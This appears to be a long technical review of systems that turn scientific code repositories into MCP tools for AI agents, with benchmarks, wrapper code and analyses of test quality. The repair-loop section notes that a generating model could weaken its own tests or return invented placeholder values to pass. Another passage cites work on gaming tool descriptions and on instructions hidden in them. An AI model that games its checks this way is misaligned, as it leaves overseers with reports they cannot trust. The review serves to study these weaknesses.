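DeployBench is a harder test. An agent receives a paper, its repository and a Linux machine without GPU drivers or any of the project's dependencies. The agent has 10 to 60 minutes, depending on the task, and may not use Docker. A hidden program then runs a short version of one of the paper's experiments and checks the output, so getting the library to import is not enough to pass. For AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models, the experiment trains on 64 examples for three steps and must produce a particular results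 file.

Wang and colleagues tested five models in OpenHands. GPT-5.3-Codex did best, solving 26 of the 51 tasks (51.0%), and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came close with 24. Gemini-3.1-Pro solved 14, while Grok-4.20 solved only six and GPT-5.4-Mini four. The five tasks that required building a Linux kernel and starting it in a virtual machine had an average success rate of 24%. All 51 tasks were feasible, since the researchers' reference script completed them.

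In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent stopped on its own, often after running a check that was weaker than the task required or that tested something else. When turning a repository into a tool, a system that accepts a broken environment will go on to write a wrapper for it and may then try to fix errors in the wrong place.

In September 2026, Pan and colleagues published newer results on 200 Python repositories, chosen to favour projects that a screening agent could not set up within ten steps. Graph2Env had a build success rate of 81.0%, compared with 71.5% for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and 52.5% for the best specialised rival. On a second measure of setup success, Graph2Env scored 59.3% and the best alternative scored 50.3%.

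These percentages are not comparable across benchmarks. RepoLaunch worked mostly on popular, maintained software and counted a build as successful if most of the project's tests passed. DeployBench used research code and required a real experiment to run. DeployBench is closer to the task of converting a scientific repository, although newer models would probably score higher on it. A conversion can succeed even with an imperfect build, since only the functions that become tools have to work.

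### What remains hard

Programs with a graphical interface often wait for a person to click something, and their useful functions may be tied to the windows and buttons. Notebooks, which mix code with text and results, can be run piece by piece in any order, so the code may rely on a value left over from a step that no longer exists. In both cases, the agent may install everything correctly and still have no code suitable for wrapping as a tool. Ouyang and colleagues classed SNAP's Python package for network analysis as unsuitable for tools even though its environment worked.

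ToolRosella handles only Python. It proposes adapters that would read an R package's metadata or a C++ project's build files, but does not report tests of them. RepoLaunch shows that agents can build most popular C and C++ projects, at an average cost of $2.68 each, including organising the tests. It was not tested on R. Python packages can bring in C++ code too, and Open Babel and NetworKit, two of the repositories on which Code2MCP failed because of environment problems, have large C++ components.

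Better engineering cannot solve the problem of private data. If a program needs patient records or a licensed dataset, an agent can install it but has no realistic input to test it with. A person with access can supply the files, as ToolMaker allows, but then the agent works on a machine that holds sensitive data. Published success rates are a poor guide to such cases. Wang and colleagues excluded projects whose data or weights were unavailable, and RepoLaunch counts a project as a failure if its tests need an access key that the agent lacks.

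### Installation already runs the code

Installing software can run code as well as download it. When Python builds a package from source, it runs build code that the package's author wrote, and it may do the same for dependencies that the agent never looked at. Compiling a C++ project also runs the project's own build scripts. An attacker can put harmful code in any of these places, and it would run before there is a wrapper to test.

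Retrying after an error adds to the exposure because each attempt may install another package. When Repo2Run installed the wrong `docx`, the only result was a failed build, but the agent had still installed a package that the project did not require. Installation usually needs an internet connection, so cutting off the network only during validation, as Code2MCP does by default, leaves this step exposed.

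## Designing and writing the tool interface

Once a repository runs, the system has to decide which of its functions an agent should be able to call. SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, has almost 2,000 files, and Code2MCP made 12 tools from it. Code2MCP's 32 successful conversions produced between 5 and 18 tools per repository, with an average of about nine. The agent therefore can't directly call most of the code in each repository.

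### Choosing what to expose

Code2MCP and ToolRosella both begin with an analysis step in which a language model writes a "Code Report", a plan for the tools. The model works from the source files, the README, the short descriptions that programmers leave inside functions, and an overview from DeepWiki, an outside service for analysing code.

Ouyang and colleagues tell the model to prefer documented public functions with limited side effects, and to skip tests, internal code and most notebooks. For each candidate tool, the report lists a name, a brief description, the inputs with their types and defaults, the outputs, any side effects, and hazards such as changing files or needing the network.

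SymPy's `integrate` function is easy to turn into a tool because it takes a formula, returns another and changes nothing else. A plotting function is a worse candidate because it may try to open a window on a machine with no screen. If a script reads a file, fits a model and draws a chart, the analysis has to separate the fitting from the rest.

Code2MCP chooses functions without knowing the user's task, so it can easily leave out an undocumented function that someone needs. ToolMaker avoids this problem because it works from a person's description of a single function. Working out how to call the chosen functions is also error-prone. Mistakes in this step were the main cause of four of Code2MCP's 18 failures, including the one on SciPy, a large scientific library, where only two of the six generated tools worked.

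### Writing the wrapper

A second model uses the Code Report to write tool definitions, tests and an adapter, which is the part of the wrapper that calls the repository's code. MCP messages can carry text, numbers and lists, but not Python objects such as SymPy formulas, so the adapter has to build these objects from text and convert the results back into text.

Code2MCP's instructions require a fixed list of typed inputs and a standard reply with the fields `success`, `result` and `error`. They also specify fixed random seeds and limits on time and memory. ToolRosella follows similar rules and makes its wrappers asynchronous, so a server can start one call before another has finished.

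### Checking the wrapper against the real code

A language model may import a function that sounds plausible but does not exist. ToolRosella's Code_check step looks for this mistake before running the wrapper. It scans the repository's modules and builds a dictionary $D$, in which $D(m)$ is the set of public functions and classes in module $m$. An import of $s$ from $m$ is valid only if

$$m \in \text{dom}(D) \quad \text{and} \quad s \in D(m).$$

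For example, the check would reject `from sympy import find_integral`, because SymPy has no function with that name. The system would then collect the relevant function signatures and class definitions from the source code and give them to a language model, which would rewrite the import and any affected tool definitions. Taken literally, the rule would also reject imports from outside packages, so it presumably applies only to the repository's own modules.

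Code_check confirms that a function exists, but not that the wrapper uses it correctly, so a wrapper that swaps two numerical inputs would pass. The check also doesn't prevent every import failure, since Di and colleagues still recorded some on the first pass.

### An integration tool for SymPy

The following wrapper is a simplified version of one that Code2MCP generated:

```python
from sympy import Symbol, integrate, sympify

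@mcp.tool(name="integrate_expression",
          description="Calculate integral of expression")
def integrate_expression(expr: str, variable: str):
    try:
        formula = sympify(expr)
        answer = integrate(formula, Symbol(variable))
        return {"success": True, "result": str(answer), "error": None}
    except Exception as problem:
        return {"success": False, "result": None, "error": str(problem)}
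```

The statement that begins with `@` registers the function as a tool. `sympify` turns the text into a SymPy formula, `integrate` does the mathematics, and `str` converts the answer back into text. The server advertises the tool with a definition like this:

```json
{
  "name": "integrate_expression",
  "description": "Calculate integral of expression",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
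    "properties": {
      "expr": { "type": "string" },
      "variable": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["expr", "variable"]
  }
}
```

To integrate ln(x² + 1), one of the examples that Ouyang and colleagues use, the agent sends these arguments:

```json
{ "expr": "ln(x**2 + 1)", "variable": "x" }
```

SymPy writes the natural logarithm as `log` and the inverse tangent as `atan`, so the result is `x*log(x**2 + 1) - 2*x + 2*atan(x)`. Integration by parts gives the same answer:

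$$\int \ln(x^2+1)\,dx = x\ln(x^2+1) - \int \frac{2x^2}{x^2+1}\,dx.$$

The remaining fraction equals $2 - \frac{2}{x^2+1}$, so

$$\int \ln(x^2+1)\,dx = x\ln(x^2+1) - 2x + 2\arctan x + C.$$

SymPy leaves out the constant $C$, and the tool's description doesn't include an instruction to add it. The agent can check the rest by passing the result to the `differentiate` tool, which Code2MCP also generated, and confirming that the derivative simplifies to ln(x² + 1).

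### Why the text needs restricting

The wrapper passes `expr` straight to `sympify`, which uses `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. SymPy's documentation warns that `sympify` "uses eval, and thus shouldn't be used on unsanitized input". The calling model writes the input, but it may copy the formula from a user's message or a web page. If the text includes a command to read a private file or start another program, Python may run it while SymPy is parsing the formula. The schema accepts any string, so it would not block the command, and the wrapper's error handling cannot undo it.

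All nine SymPy tools that Ouyang and colleagues published import `sympify`, even though their instructions told the model to validate inputs. `sympify` calls `eval`, which allows arbitrary code to run. An ordinary code checker could easily miss this because the call is inside SymPy rather than in the tools' own code. Astral's *suspicious-eval-usage (S307)* rule for Python, for example, flags direct calls to `eval`.

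SymPy's *Best Practices* advises against string inputs in general, but an MCP tool has to receive a formula in some form that fits in a JSON message. A safer wrapper can read the text without running it and build the formula from a short list of permitted parts:

```python
import ast, operator
import sympy as sp

FUNCTIONS = {"ln": sp.log, "log": sp.log, "exp": sp.exp,
             "sin": sp.sin, "cos": sp.cos}
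OPERATORS = {ast.Add: operator.add, ast.Sub: operator.sub,
             ast.Mult: operator.mul, ast.Div: operator.truediv,
             ast.Pow: operator.pow}

def build(node, x):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) is int:
        return sp.Integer(node.value)
    if isinstance(node, ast.Name) and node.id == x.name:
        return x
    if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and type(node.op) in OPERATORS:
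        return OPERATORS[type(node.op)](
            build(node.left, x), build(node.right, x))
    if (isinstance(node, ast.Call) and isinstance(node.func, ast.Name)
            and node.func.id in FUNCTIONS
            and len(node.args) == 1 and not node.keywords):
        return FUNCTIONS[node.func.id](build(node.args[0], x))
    raise ValueError("Unsupported expression")
```

The wrapper would then replace `sympify(expr)` with `build(ast.parse(expr, mode="eval").body, x)`, where `x` is `sp.Symbol(variable)`. Although the mode is called `eval`, `ast.parse` only turns the text into a tree and doesn't run it. For ln(x² + 1), `build` finds a permitted function, a sum, a power, the variable and two whole numbers. It rejects calls to functions outside the list. A full version would also need to handle decimals and minus signs.

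This keeps the input from reaching `eval`, but a short formula with enormous exponents could still use up the machine's memory, so the tool also needs limits on input size and running time. The small package *safersympify* takes a similar approach, allowing only listed operators and functions, but according to its documentation it does not prevent every attack. Restricting only the names available to `eval` is weaker, because Python code can often reach other functions through the objects it already has.

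### A few broad tools or many narrow ones

Code2MCP makes a separate tool for each SymPy operation instead of exposing the whole library through one tool with an `operation` input that accepts "integrate", "factor" and so on. Narrow tools can have short, exact schemas. For example, integration needs a formula and a variable, while solving a system of equations needs two lists. A single tool would have to accept both combinations. Model Context Protocol has allowed the full range of JSON Schema rules since July 2026, so a schema can make some inputs depend on others, but such schemas are long and hard to read.

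Narrow tools take up more total space in a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. According to *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), existing MCP implementations put full tool schemas and outputs into this window. A large set of tools therefore leaves less room for the task itself.

How a tool groups its inputs can also affect whether a model chooses it. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP*, compared tools for creating a GitHub issue that differed only in whether the inputs were separate fields or grouped in one object. In tests with three tools, five models chose one with separate fields in at least 93% of trials. Random choice would have done so in one third or two thirds of trials, depending on how many of the three tools had separate fields. Four of the five models also preferred separate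 fields in a tool for placing orders. This is a good reason to avoid a broad tool with one catch-all input.

Foam-Agent is a system that sets up fluid simulations. Code2MCP's tools for making the mesh and running the simulation each take a catch-all input called `requirements`, which contains a description in ordinary language. This is convenient, but the schema cannot require a flow speed or check its unit. Separate fields for the main physical quantities would make mistakes easier to catch.

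### Which defaults to fix

A default is the value a tool uses when the caller does not provide one. Wrappers should fix settings that the caller has no reason to choose, such as the random seed or the folder for temporary files. Code2MCP's tool for predicting protein structures sensibly runs on the CPU by default and rejects sequences longer than 1,024 amino acids unless the caller raises the limit.

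Settings that change the scientific answer need more care. Code2MCP's tool for the Z-transform, which converts a sequence into an infinite sum, first tries to compute the exact result with SymPy. If that raises an error, the tool adds up the first 101 terms and returns the result in the same form, with no warning. An agent could easily report this approximation as exact. It would be better to return an error and let the agent request a partial sum.

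### Units, errors and uncertainty

Several of Code2MCP's published wrappers lose information that the caller needs. The protein analysis tool returns `molecular_weight` without a unit. Naming the field `molecular_weight_da` would show that the value is in daltons. The tool also deletes every character that does not stand for one of the 20 standard amino acids before it analyses the sequence. If a sequence contains an X for an unknown amino acid, the reported weight is too low, though the agent might notice this from the returned sequence and length.

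SymPy's Laplace transform returns a formula and the conditions under which it is valid, but Code2MCP's wrapper keeps only the formula. The transform of $e^{at}$, for example, is $1/(s-a)$, which holds only when the real part of $s$ is greater than that of $a$.

Failures can also look like successes. When SymPy cannot integrate $x^x$, it returns the unevaluated expression `Integral(x**x, x)`, and the wrapper reports `"success": true`. When a calculation raises an error, the wrapper catches it and sends an ordinary reply with `success` set to false. MCP's `isError` flag would normally stay false, so a host that checks only that flag would miss the failure.

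Predictions should come with a measure of confidence. Ouyang and colleagues describe an agent that uses a plot of predicted errors to judge whether a protein structure is reliable. But the structure tool in their appendix returns only a file path and a few details about the run. If it also returned a summary of the model's confidence, the agent could use that to decide whether to use the structure. The Model Context Protocol also allows a tool definition to include an output schema, so the agent can know in advance that a result has a confidence field.

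### Long jobs and saved state

Some calculations run for hours. Code2MCP's simulation tool for Foam-Agent returns nothing until the whole workflow has finished, so a lost connection could leave the agent without a result. A better design has one tool that starts the job and returns an identifier, a second that reports progress and a third that fetches the result. ToolRosella's asynchronous wrappers let a server handle other calls while a job runs, but they do not provide a job identifier.

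Tounoussi and colleagues found a case in an MCP server for scientific papers, which has separate tools for downloading and reading a paper. A user reported that the server converted papers in the background, which interrupted the step from downloading to reading. A download tool should make clear whether the paper is ready to read.

MCP dropped sessions in July 2026, so a server can no longer use them to tell which earlier calls belong together. Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* explains that long-running work now needs explicit identifiers or durable storage. For a shorter interruption, such as a missing input, Model Context Protocol specifies that the server asks for the input and may attach a `requestState` value, which the client sends back with the answer.

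Foam-Agent's tools identify each simulation by its folder. The simulation tool writes to `case_dir`, and the agent passes the same folder to the plotting tool. The default folder is always `./output`, so a second simulation could overwrite the first. Creating a new folder for each run would prevent this.

### What the calling model sees

The calling model chooses a tool from its name, description and input schema. It normally doesn't see the implementation, so it may choose a bad tool with an attractive description over a good tool with a poor one. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* that some edits to the description alone could make models use a tool far more often. Descriptions can also contain hidden instructions, which is a security problem.

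Many tool descriptions are poor. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 856 tools on 103 servers and found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions and an unclear purpose in 56%. Both official and community servers had these problems. A language model scored the descriptions against a demanding checklist, so the 97.1% figure partly reflects the checklist's strictness.

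One example is a tool for historical share prices. Its description called for either a `period` or "start and end", but did not list the start and end as inputs or give a date format. A model asked about one month might request several years of prices. The revised server added `start_date` and `end_date` in the form yyyy-mm-dd, so the model could request only the dates it needed.

More detailed tool descriptions do not always help. When Hasan and colleagues expanded the descriptions, the median task success rate rose by 5.85 percentage points, but the number of steps rose by 67.46% and performance fell in 16.67% of cases. Removing the examples from the expanded descriptions caused no statistically significant loss, so shorter descriptions may work just as well.

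Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 10,831 servers in *From Docs to Descriptions*. They counted 3,449 cases in which the description gave the wrong meaning for an input and 3,093 in which it did not explain the return value. In one test, GPT-4o mini chose a well-described server over equivalent servers 72% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. That model is small and now old, so the size of the effect may not apply to current models.

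The study by Li and colleagues used models from 2026 and separated the effects of each part of a tool's definition. For each comparison, they changed only the server name, tool name, description or input schema, and varied the order of the tools. They modelled the probability of choosing tool $i$ as

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta x_i + \gamma_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta x_j + \gamma_j}},$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the tool has the more common or more complete version of the changed part and 0 otherwise, $\beta$ is the effect of that version, and $\gamma_i$ is the effect of the tool's place in the list. Among statistically significant results, the median size of $\beta$ was 3.82 for input schemas and 1.48 for server names. With position held equal, these values correspond to odds of about 46 to 1 and 4 to 1.

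Renaming a tool's input could greatly change how often agents chose the tool. In a choice between two email tools, renaming the input `to` as `recipient_id` reduced the tool's share of choices to 1% to 10%, probably because the new name suggests an account number rather than an address. Renaming it `receiver` left the share at 35% to 51%. Giving both versions the same written explanation of the input removed the disadvantage of `recipient_id`. Agents also tended to choose a tool more often when its description explained its inputs or return values.

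When two tools for placing orders differed only in their names, all five models picked the first one in at least 92% of trials. But when a request needed a copy sent to a second person, every model picked the only email tool that could do this, even when it came second. The models evidently used the schema to judge whether a tool suited the request. Li and colleagues never ran the tools, and they turned off or minimised the models' extended reasoning, so agents that think for longer may depend less on such details.

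For the SymPy tool, these findings suggest keeping the two separate inputs and explaining them:

```json
{
  "name": "integrate_expression",
  "description": "Find an indefinite integral of a function of one variable. Omits the constant of integration. Returns an error if SymPy finds no closed form.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "expr": {
        "type": "string",
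        "maxLength": 200,
        "description": "Function to integrate, such as ln(x**2 + 1). Write powers with **."
      },
      "variable": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Variable of integration, such as x."
      }
    },
    "required": ["expr", "variable"]
  }
}
```

To match this description, the wrapper would also have to check whether SymPy's answer still contains an unevaluated integral and return an error if it does.

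## Testing and repairing the generated tool

Generated wrappers often fail the first time they run. Code2MCP's first attempt worked for about half of the repositories in its evaluation, and ToolRosella's for about a third. Both systems therefore test and rewrite the wrapper in a repair loop, which raises both success rates to just over 60%. But a tool can pass and still give wrong answers, because many of the tests only check whether it runs.

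### Code2MCP's repair loop

Ouyang and colleagues give Code2MCP's loop in pseudocode, which amounts to this:

```
r = 0
success = false
while not success and r < B:
    run the tests
    if all tests pass:
        success = true
    else:
        find the cause and write a repair plan
        rewrite the files, following the plan
        r = r + 1
package the files
```

Here `r` is the number of rounds and `B` is the maximum. When a test fails, Python prints a traceback, which lists the function calls that led to the error. A reviewing model reads the traceback together with the failing test, the wrapper and the Code Report. It classifies the problem, for example as a bad import, a wrong file path or a version conflict, and writes a plan that names the files and blocks of code to change. Its instructions are to make the smallest change that works, keep each tool's inputs and outputs the same,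 and add no new network calls. Without such limits, the model could easily break tools that already worked.

The pseudocode has two gaps. If `B` is 3, the system runs the tests and then rewrites the files three times, so it never tests the last rewrite. It also packages the files whether or not the tests passed, although the accompanying text describes packaging as a step that follows success. Adding a final test run and packaging only files that pass would fix both gaps in a similar loop.

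A bigger concern is that the model may control the tests. The pseudocode lists them among the files that the model generates, so, taken literally, it would allow a repair that weakens a test instead of fixing the tool. The model could also pass a test by making the wrapper return an invented value. The description of one published protein tool includes the words "no placeholder fallback", which suggests that an earlier version may have done this. In their evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues reduced the risk by choosing the functions that had to work before the conversion began, based on each repository's documentation.

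ToolRosella's loop is very similar. Its reviewing model also receives structural information about the original repository. The published results cover three rounds of repair.

### ToolMaker's clean restarts

ToolMaker runs the new function on the one example in the user's task description instead of generating tests. A model then checks the result and any printed messages for signs of failure. The example includes inputs but no expected answer, so the model can only judge whether the result is plausible.

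If the model finds a problem, an agent investigates the cause. ToolMaker has not yet reset the environment at this point, so the agent can open files that the failed run left behind. A model then rewrites the function and summarises what went wrong and how it tried to fix it. Before the next run, ToolMaker sets

$$e \leftarrow \bar{e}, \qquad h \leftarrow \bar{h} \oplus \sigma \oplus m_{\text{code}}.$$

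The environment $e$ goes back to $\bar{e}$, the snapshot taken after installation. The conversation $h$ goes back to $\bar{h}$, its state after the model planned the function, with the summaries $\sigma$ of all earlier attempts and the latest code $m_{\text{code}}$ added. The summaries give the model a record of what it has tried, so it doesn't have to reread pages of old error messages. Code2MCP's pseudocode has no reset and no record of earlier attempts, so leftover files could affect the next test and the model could try the same fix twice.

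If the investigating agent installs a missing package, the reset removes it before the next run. The loop can only repair the function, so the function would have to install the package itself every time someone called it. But the reset also ensures that the finished function has run in exactly the environment ToolMaker delivers.

In one task from Wölflein and colleagues' evaluation, ToolMaker had to build a tool that trains a model on pathology slides using software called STAMP. After some failures, it found that STAMP has to extract features from the images before it can train on them, and it wrote a function that does both. This took nine rounds of the loop and 33 actions.

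ToolMaker's pseudocode has no limit on the number of rounds. In one experiment with a cheaper model, ToolMaker ran for 30 rounds and cost $2.74 while building a tool for training nnU-Net, a medical imaging system, and the tool failed every test. A limit like Code2MCP's would have saved most of that money.

### How often conversion succeeds

The three evaluations use different definitions of success, so the percentages in this table do not rank the systems.

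| System | Test set | What counts as success | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolMaker | 15 tasks | One function passes every test for its task | – | 12 (80%) |
| Code2MCP | 50 repositories | The environment builds, the server starts and at least three documented functions work | 24 (48%) | 32 (64%) |
| ToolRosella | 122 repositories | At least three tools return valid outputs | 41 (33.6%) | 75 (61.5%) |

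#### ToolMaker

Wölflein and colleagues' benchmark consists mostly of medical tasks. Each task has two or three test calls, with inputs that ToolMaker did not have while building the tool. The 42 calls come with 124 unit tests, short programs that each check one property of the result, such as its size or value. ToolMaker built 12 correct tools at an average cost of $0.94 each. OpenHands built three correct tools and cost $0.15 per attempt.

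The comparison slightly favours ToolMaker, which used GPT-4o for most steps but o1-mini, a reasoning model, to plan and write the code, while OpenHands used GPT-4o throughout. The difference in models can't explain the whole gap, because ToolMaker still won by nine tools to one when both systems used o3-mini. But these models are now old and general coding agents have improved since, so the gap is probably smaller today.

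One of ToolMaker's three failures came from an unrepresentative example in the task description. A tool for analysing proteins worked on two of its three test calls but failed when the sequence contained a mask, a symbol that hides one amino acid. The example had no mask. When Wölflein and colleagues added one and ran ToolMaker again, the new tool passed every test.

#### Code2MCP

Code2MCP used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o to convert the 50 repositories, which come from ten scientific fields. The repair loop recovered eight repositories that had failed the first test.

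Ouyang and colleagues report that repair succeeded for eight out of 19 repositories, or 42.1%. But 24 of the 50 repositories passed the first test, so 26 failed it. Excluding the 12 of these whose environments could not be rebuilt would leave 14, not 19. The results for individual repositories list at least one round of repair for 17 of the 18 that never succeeded, so almost all of the 26 seem to have gone through repair. With 26 as the denominator, the repair success rate is 31%. The final success rate of 64% stays the same.

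All eight repositories recovered through repair needed only one or two rounds. Three others, MNE-Python, PySCF and Gensim, still failed after a third round. In a separate experiment on five repositories, Ouyang and colleagues found that one to three rounds could fix most initial failures, but this looks optimistic compared with the results for the full set of 50.

The repository totals also don't show failures of individual tools. In the 32 successful conversions, 271 of the 302 tools passed, and 22 conversions included at least one tool that failed. Astropy, a large astronomy library, counts as a success although only five of its eight tools passed, while PySCF counts as a failure with ten of twelve passing. Recording a result for each tool would be more useful, because a host could then offer the ten PySCF tools that passed and leave out the other two.

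#### ToolRosella

The evaluation by Di and colleagues covers 35 subfields. In it, 81 repositories failed at first, often because of environment problems. Repair recovered 34 of them, 19 in the first round and 15 over the next two.

Human engineers working with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, converted 110 of the 122 repositories (90.2%). They therefore converted at least 35 of the 47 that ToolRosella could not. The same model working alone in a single pass converted only ten (8.2%).

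The 8.2% is a weak baseline because a model limited to a single pass cannot run its code, read the error and try again, as coding agents routinely do. ToolRosella's first pass also appears to include some repair, because a separate step corrects invalid imports before the main loop starts. A fairer comparison would be with GPT-5.3-Codex using its own repair loop and no engineer. Ouyang and colleagues tested a similar setup, a single GPT-4 agent that debugged its wrapper from the error messages. It finished sooner than Code2MCP but succeeded less often. That result may not hold for a 2026 model.

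### ToolRosella's 4.4-fold speedup

ToolRosella took an average of 7.2 minutes per repository and the engineers took 31.6, a 4.4-fold speedup. In their abstract, Di and colleagues report this speedup alongside the 61.5% success rate after repair. But they define the comparison as one between the engineers and ToolRosella's first pass, before the repair loop, and they don't say that the 7.2 minutes include repair.

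The average also counts failed attempts, which save nobody any time. Dividing it by the success rate gives the time spent for each repository that ends up working. For the engineers, this is 31.6 / 0.902, or about 35 minutes. ToolRosella's figure depends on what the 7.2 minutes cover:

| What the 7.2 minutes cover | Calculation | Minutes per working repository | Gain over engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
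| First pass only | 7.2 / 0.336 | 21.4 | 1.6-fold |
| First pass and three repair rounds | 7.2 / 0.615 | 11.7 | 3.0-fold |

The paper's wording suggests that the first row is correct, which would mean the time for the full process, with its 61.5% success rate, is unknown. ToolRosella would match the engineers at about 21.5 minutes per repository (35 × 0.615), so it would lose its advantage if repair added more than about 14 minutes on average.

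Engineers' time matters as well as elapsed time, because it is expensive and ToolRosella can convert many repositories at once. A team could run ToolRosella on all 122 repositories and give engineers only the 47 failures. If each failure took the usual 31.6 minutes, the engineers would spend about 12 minutes per repository across the full set, saving more than half of their time, although the failures are probably harder than average.

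The time saved also depends heavily on the human baseline. In the Code2MCP evaluation, graduate students who wrote wrappers from scratch took hours, while Code2MCP took tens of minutes. The engineers in the ToolRosella study had an AI assistant and took about half an hour. The two studies used different repositories, but much of the time saved in the older Code2MCP comparison may be available to anyone with a coding assistant.

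### What a passing test shows

If three tools from a repository work, the server starts, the imports are valid, and the functions accept inputs and return output in the right form. The calculation may still not suit the user's question.

Suppose that a tool called `variance` receives the data 2, 4, 6. The mean is 4, and the squared distances from it are 4, 0 and 4, which add up to 8. There are two standard ways to finish:

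$$\sigma^2 = \frac{8}{3} \approx 2.67, \qquad s^2 = \frac{8}{3-1} = 4.$$

The population variance $\sigma^2$ is correct if the three values are all the data of interest, but the sample variance $s^2$ is the usual choice if they are a sample from a larger population. Popular Python libraries have different defaults. NumPy's `var` returns the population variance, 2.67, and the pandas version returns the sample variance, 4, so the tool's answer may depend on which library the repository's author used.

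An automatic test might look like this:

```python
result = variance([2, 4, 6])
assert result is not None
assert isinstance(result, float)
assert result >= 0
assert abs(result - 4) < 0.01
```

Both versions of the tool pass the first three checks, but only one passes the last. Whoever writes that last check has to know that the user wants the sample variance, which they can't learn from the repository's code. If one model writes both the wrapper and the test, it will probably make the same assumption in both.

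The choice of test data also matters. For $n$ values, the two answers differ by a factor of $n/(n-1)$, which is 1.5 for three values but only about 1.001 for a thousand. A test with a large dataset and a tolerance of 1% would therefore miss the difference.

### A biomarker tool with the wrong p-value

The ToolMaker benchmark includes a real tool with this kind of problem. Its task was to test whether a proposed biomarker, measured from images of tumour tissue, helps predict how long patients survive. It had to return a hazard ratio, which measures how strongly the biomarker is linked to the risk of death, and a p-value, which indicates how surprising such a link would be if it were due only to chance.

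ToolMaker's function ran without errors on both test calls and returned the right types of output, but the p-value was wrong both times. ToolMaker's check had accepted the function after one round. Someone relying on this tool could draw the wrong conclusion about whether a biomarker is worth pursuing.

Wölflein and colleagues ran ToolMaker and OpenHands with several models and settings. Six of the runs produced a biomarker tool that could be tested, and all six passed four of the six tests and failed on both calls. Careless coding is unlikely to produce such a consistent result. The task description may leave some statistical choice open, as the word "variance" does, and the models may all have chosen differently from the people who wrote the tests.

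The benchmark would probably reveal more errors of this kind if it checked more values. Judging by their names, the unit tests for five of the 15 tasks compare the tool's numbers or predictions with expected ones. ToolMaker passed three of these five tasks and nine of the other ten, where the tests mostly check the type or shape of the result, or whether an output file exists. For instance, the tests for a tool that turns retinal images into lists of numbers are named only for status, shape and type. If that is all they check, a list of random numbers of the right length would pass.

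These numbers are small, and some tests may check more than their names suggest. Still, the 80% success rate partly measures whether the tools run. Wölflein and colleagues warn that passing the tests doesn't guarantee correct results, and that clinical research would need further validation by experts.

### Checking against published results

The expected answers can also come from the original research. *Paper2Agent* (Miao, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a paper and its code into an MCP server. The system runs each new tool on example data and compares the output with the results and figures reported in the original codebase. If they differ, an agent corrects the code or the environment until the results match. The system then locks the tool so that every later call runs the same code, and adds a link to the original source.

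The main test used AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA. Paper2Agent made 22 tools from it in about three hours, without human help. Miao and colleagues then asked three agents 15 questions from AlphaGenome's tutorial and 15 new ones. The researchers checked the answers to the new questions by running the original code.

| Agent | Tutorial questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
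| Agent with the Paper2Agent tools | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Claude Code with the AlphaGenome repository | 9 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Biomni, a biomedical agent | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

The new questions are the better test, because Paper2Agent may have used the tutorial examples to check its tools. A perfect score on 30 questions is also not conclusive, since a system with a true accuracy of 95% would get all 30 right about one time in five. Miao and colleagues report similar matches with human results for two other packages, but all three are case studies, so they don't give a success rate across a large set of papers.

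This method tests whether a tool matches the original code, so a tool that reproduces the code's mistakes will pass. If a paper used the population variance where it needed the sample variance, a faithful tool would return 2.67 and pass. A match on the paper's own data is also limited evidence that the tool will work on new data. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, warns that agents made from papers must respect the limits of the original method and avoid unsupported extrapolation.

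Even accurate tools may not settle a scientific question. Miao and colleagues asked the AlphaGenome agent why one DNA variant is linked to LDL cholesterol. It named *SORT1* as the most likely causal gene, while the AlphaGenome paper had emphasised *CELSR2* and *PSRC1*. AlphaGenome scored those two genes slightly higher (0.99998 each) than *SORT1* (0.99982), but the agent also considered *SORT1*'s known role in cholesterol transport. A separate database linked the variant to the activity of all three genes. Miao and colleagues present the disagreement as a strength, because users can re-examine published conclusions this way. However, checking the tools' numbers would not have settled which gene was responsible.

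Many repositories can't be checked like this because the data are missing or the code no longer gives the published result. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes a research format that includes full specifications, failed attempts and raw outputs. On two benchmarks, the format raised agents' success rate in reproducing results from 57.4% to 64.4%. Reproducing a whole study is harder than matching one example, but the modest gain suggests that better documentation alone won't solve the problem.

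### Asking a model to judge

The easiest way to check a tool's output is to have a model judge it, because this requires neither a known answer nor a published result. A model can detect an error message inside an apparently successful reply, an empty list, or a probability greater than 1. But it tends to miss wrong answers that look reasonable, like the p-value in the biomarker task.

The model might do better if it read the code as well as the result and knew the user's purpose. A variance of 2.67 looks fine by itself, but a reviewer who sees that the function divides by $n$ and knows that the user has a sample can spot the mismatch.

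Miao and colleagues had experts who knew the method check answers by hand, and left using models as judges to future work. Expert checking is more trustworthy than judging by models, but it is hard to do for hundreds of repositories.

The checks would treat the variance tool as follows:

| Check | What it requires | Result for the data 2, 4, 6 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test of type or shape | A description of the output | Accepts both 2.67 and 4 | Does not examine the answer |
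| Unit test of value | A known answer | Accepts only the expected value | The expected value may be wrong for the user's purpose |
| Comparison with published results | The original data, results and working code | Accepts whichever version the paper used | Repeats the paper's mistakes |
| Model's judgement | A task description and the output | Probably accepts both, unless the model knows the data are a sample | Misses plausible errors |

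For a simple tool, much of the risk comes from an ambiguous name. Naming the wrapped function `sample_variance` and stating in its description that it divides by $n-1$ lets the calling agent choose the right calculation. A permanent test that checks for a result of 4 on the data 2, 4, 6 prevents a later repair from changing the calculation unnoticed.

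## Planning and chaining calls across tools

Many requests take several calls, sometimes to tools from different repositories. The agent has to choose the tools, put the calls in a workable order and turn each result into an input for the next. A mistake in any of these steps can make the chain give a wrong answer, even if every tool in it has passed its tests.

### From a request to a sequence of calls

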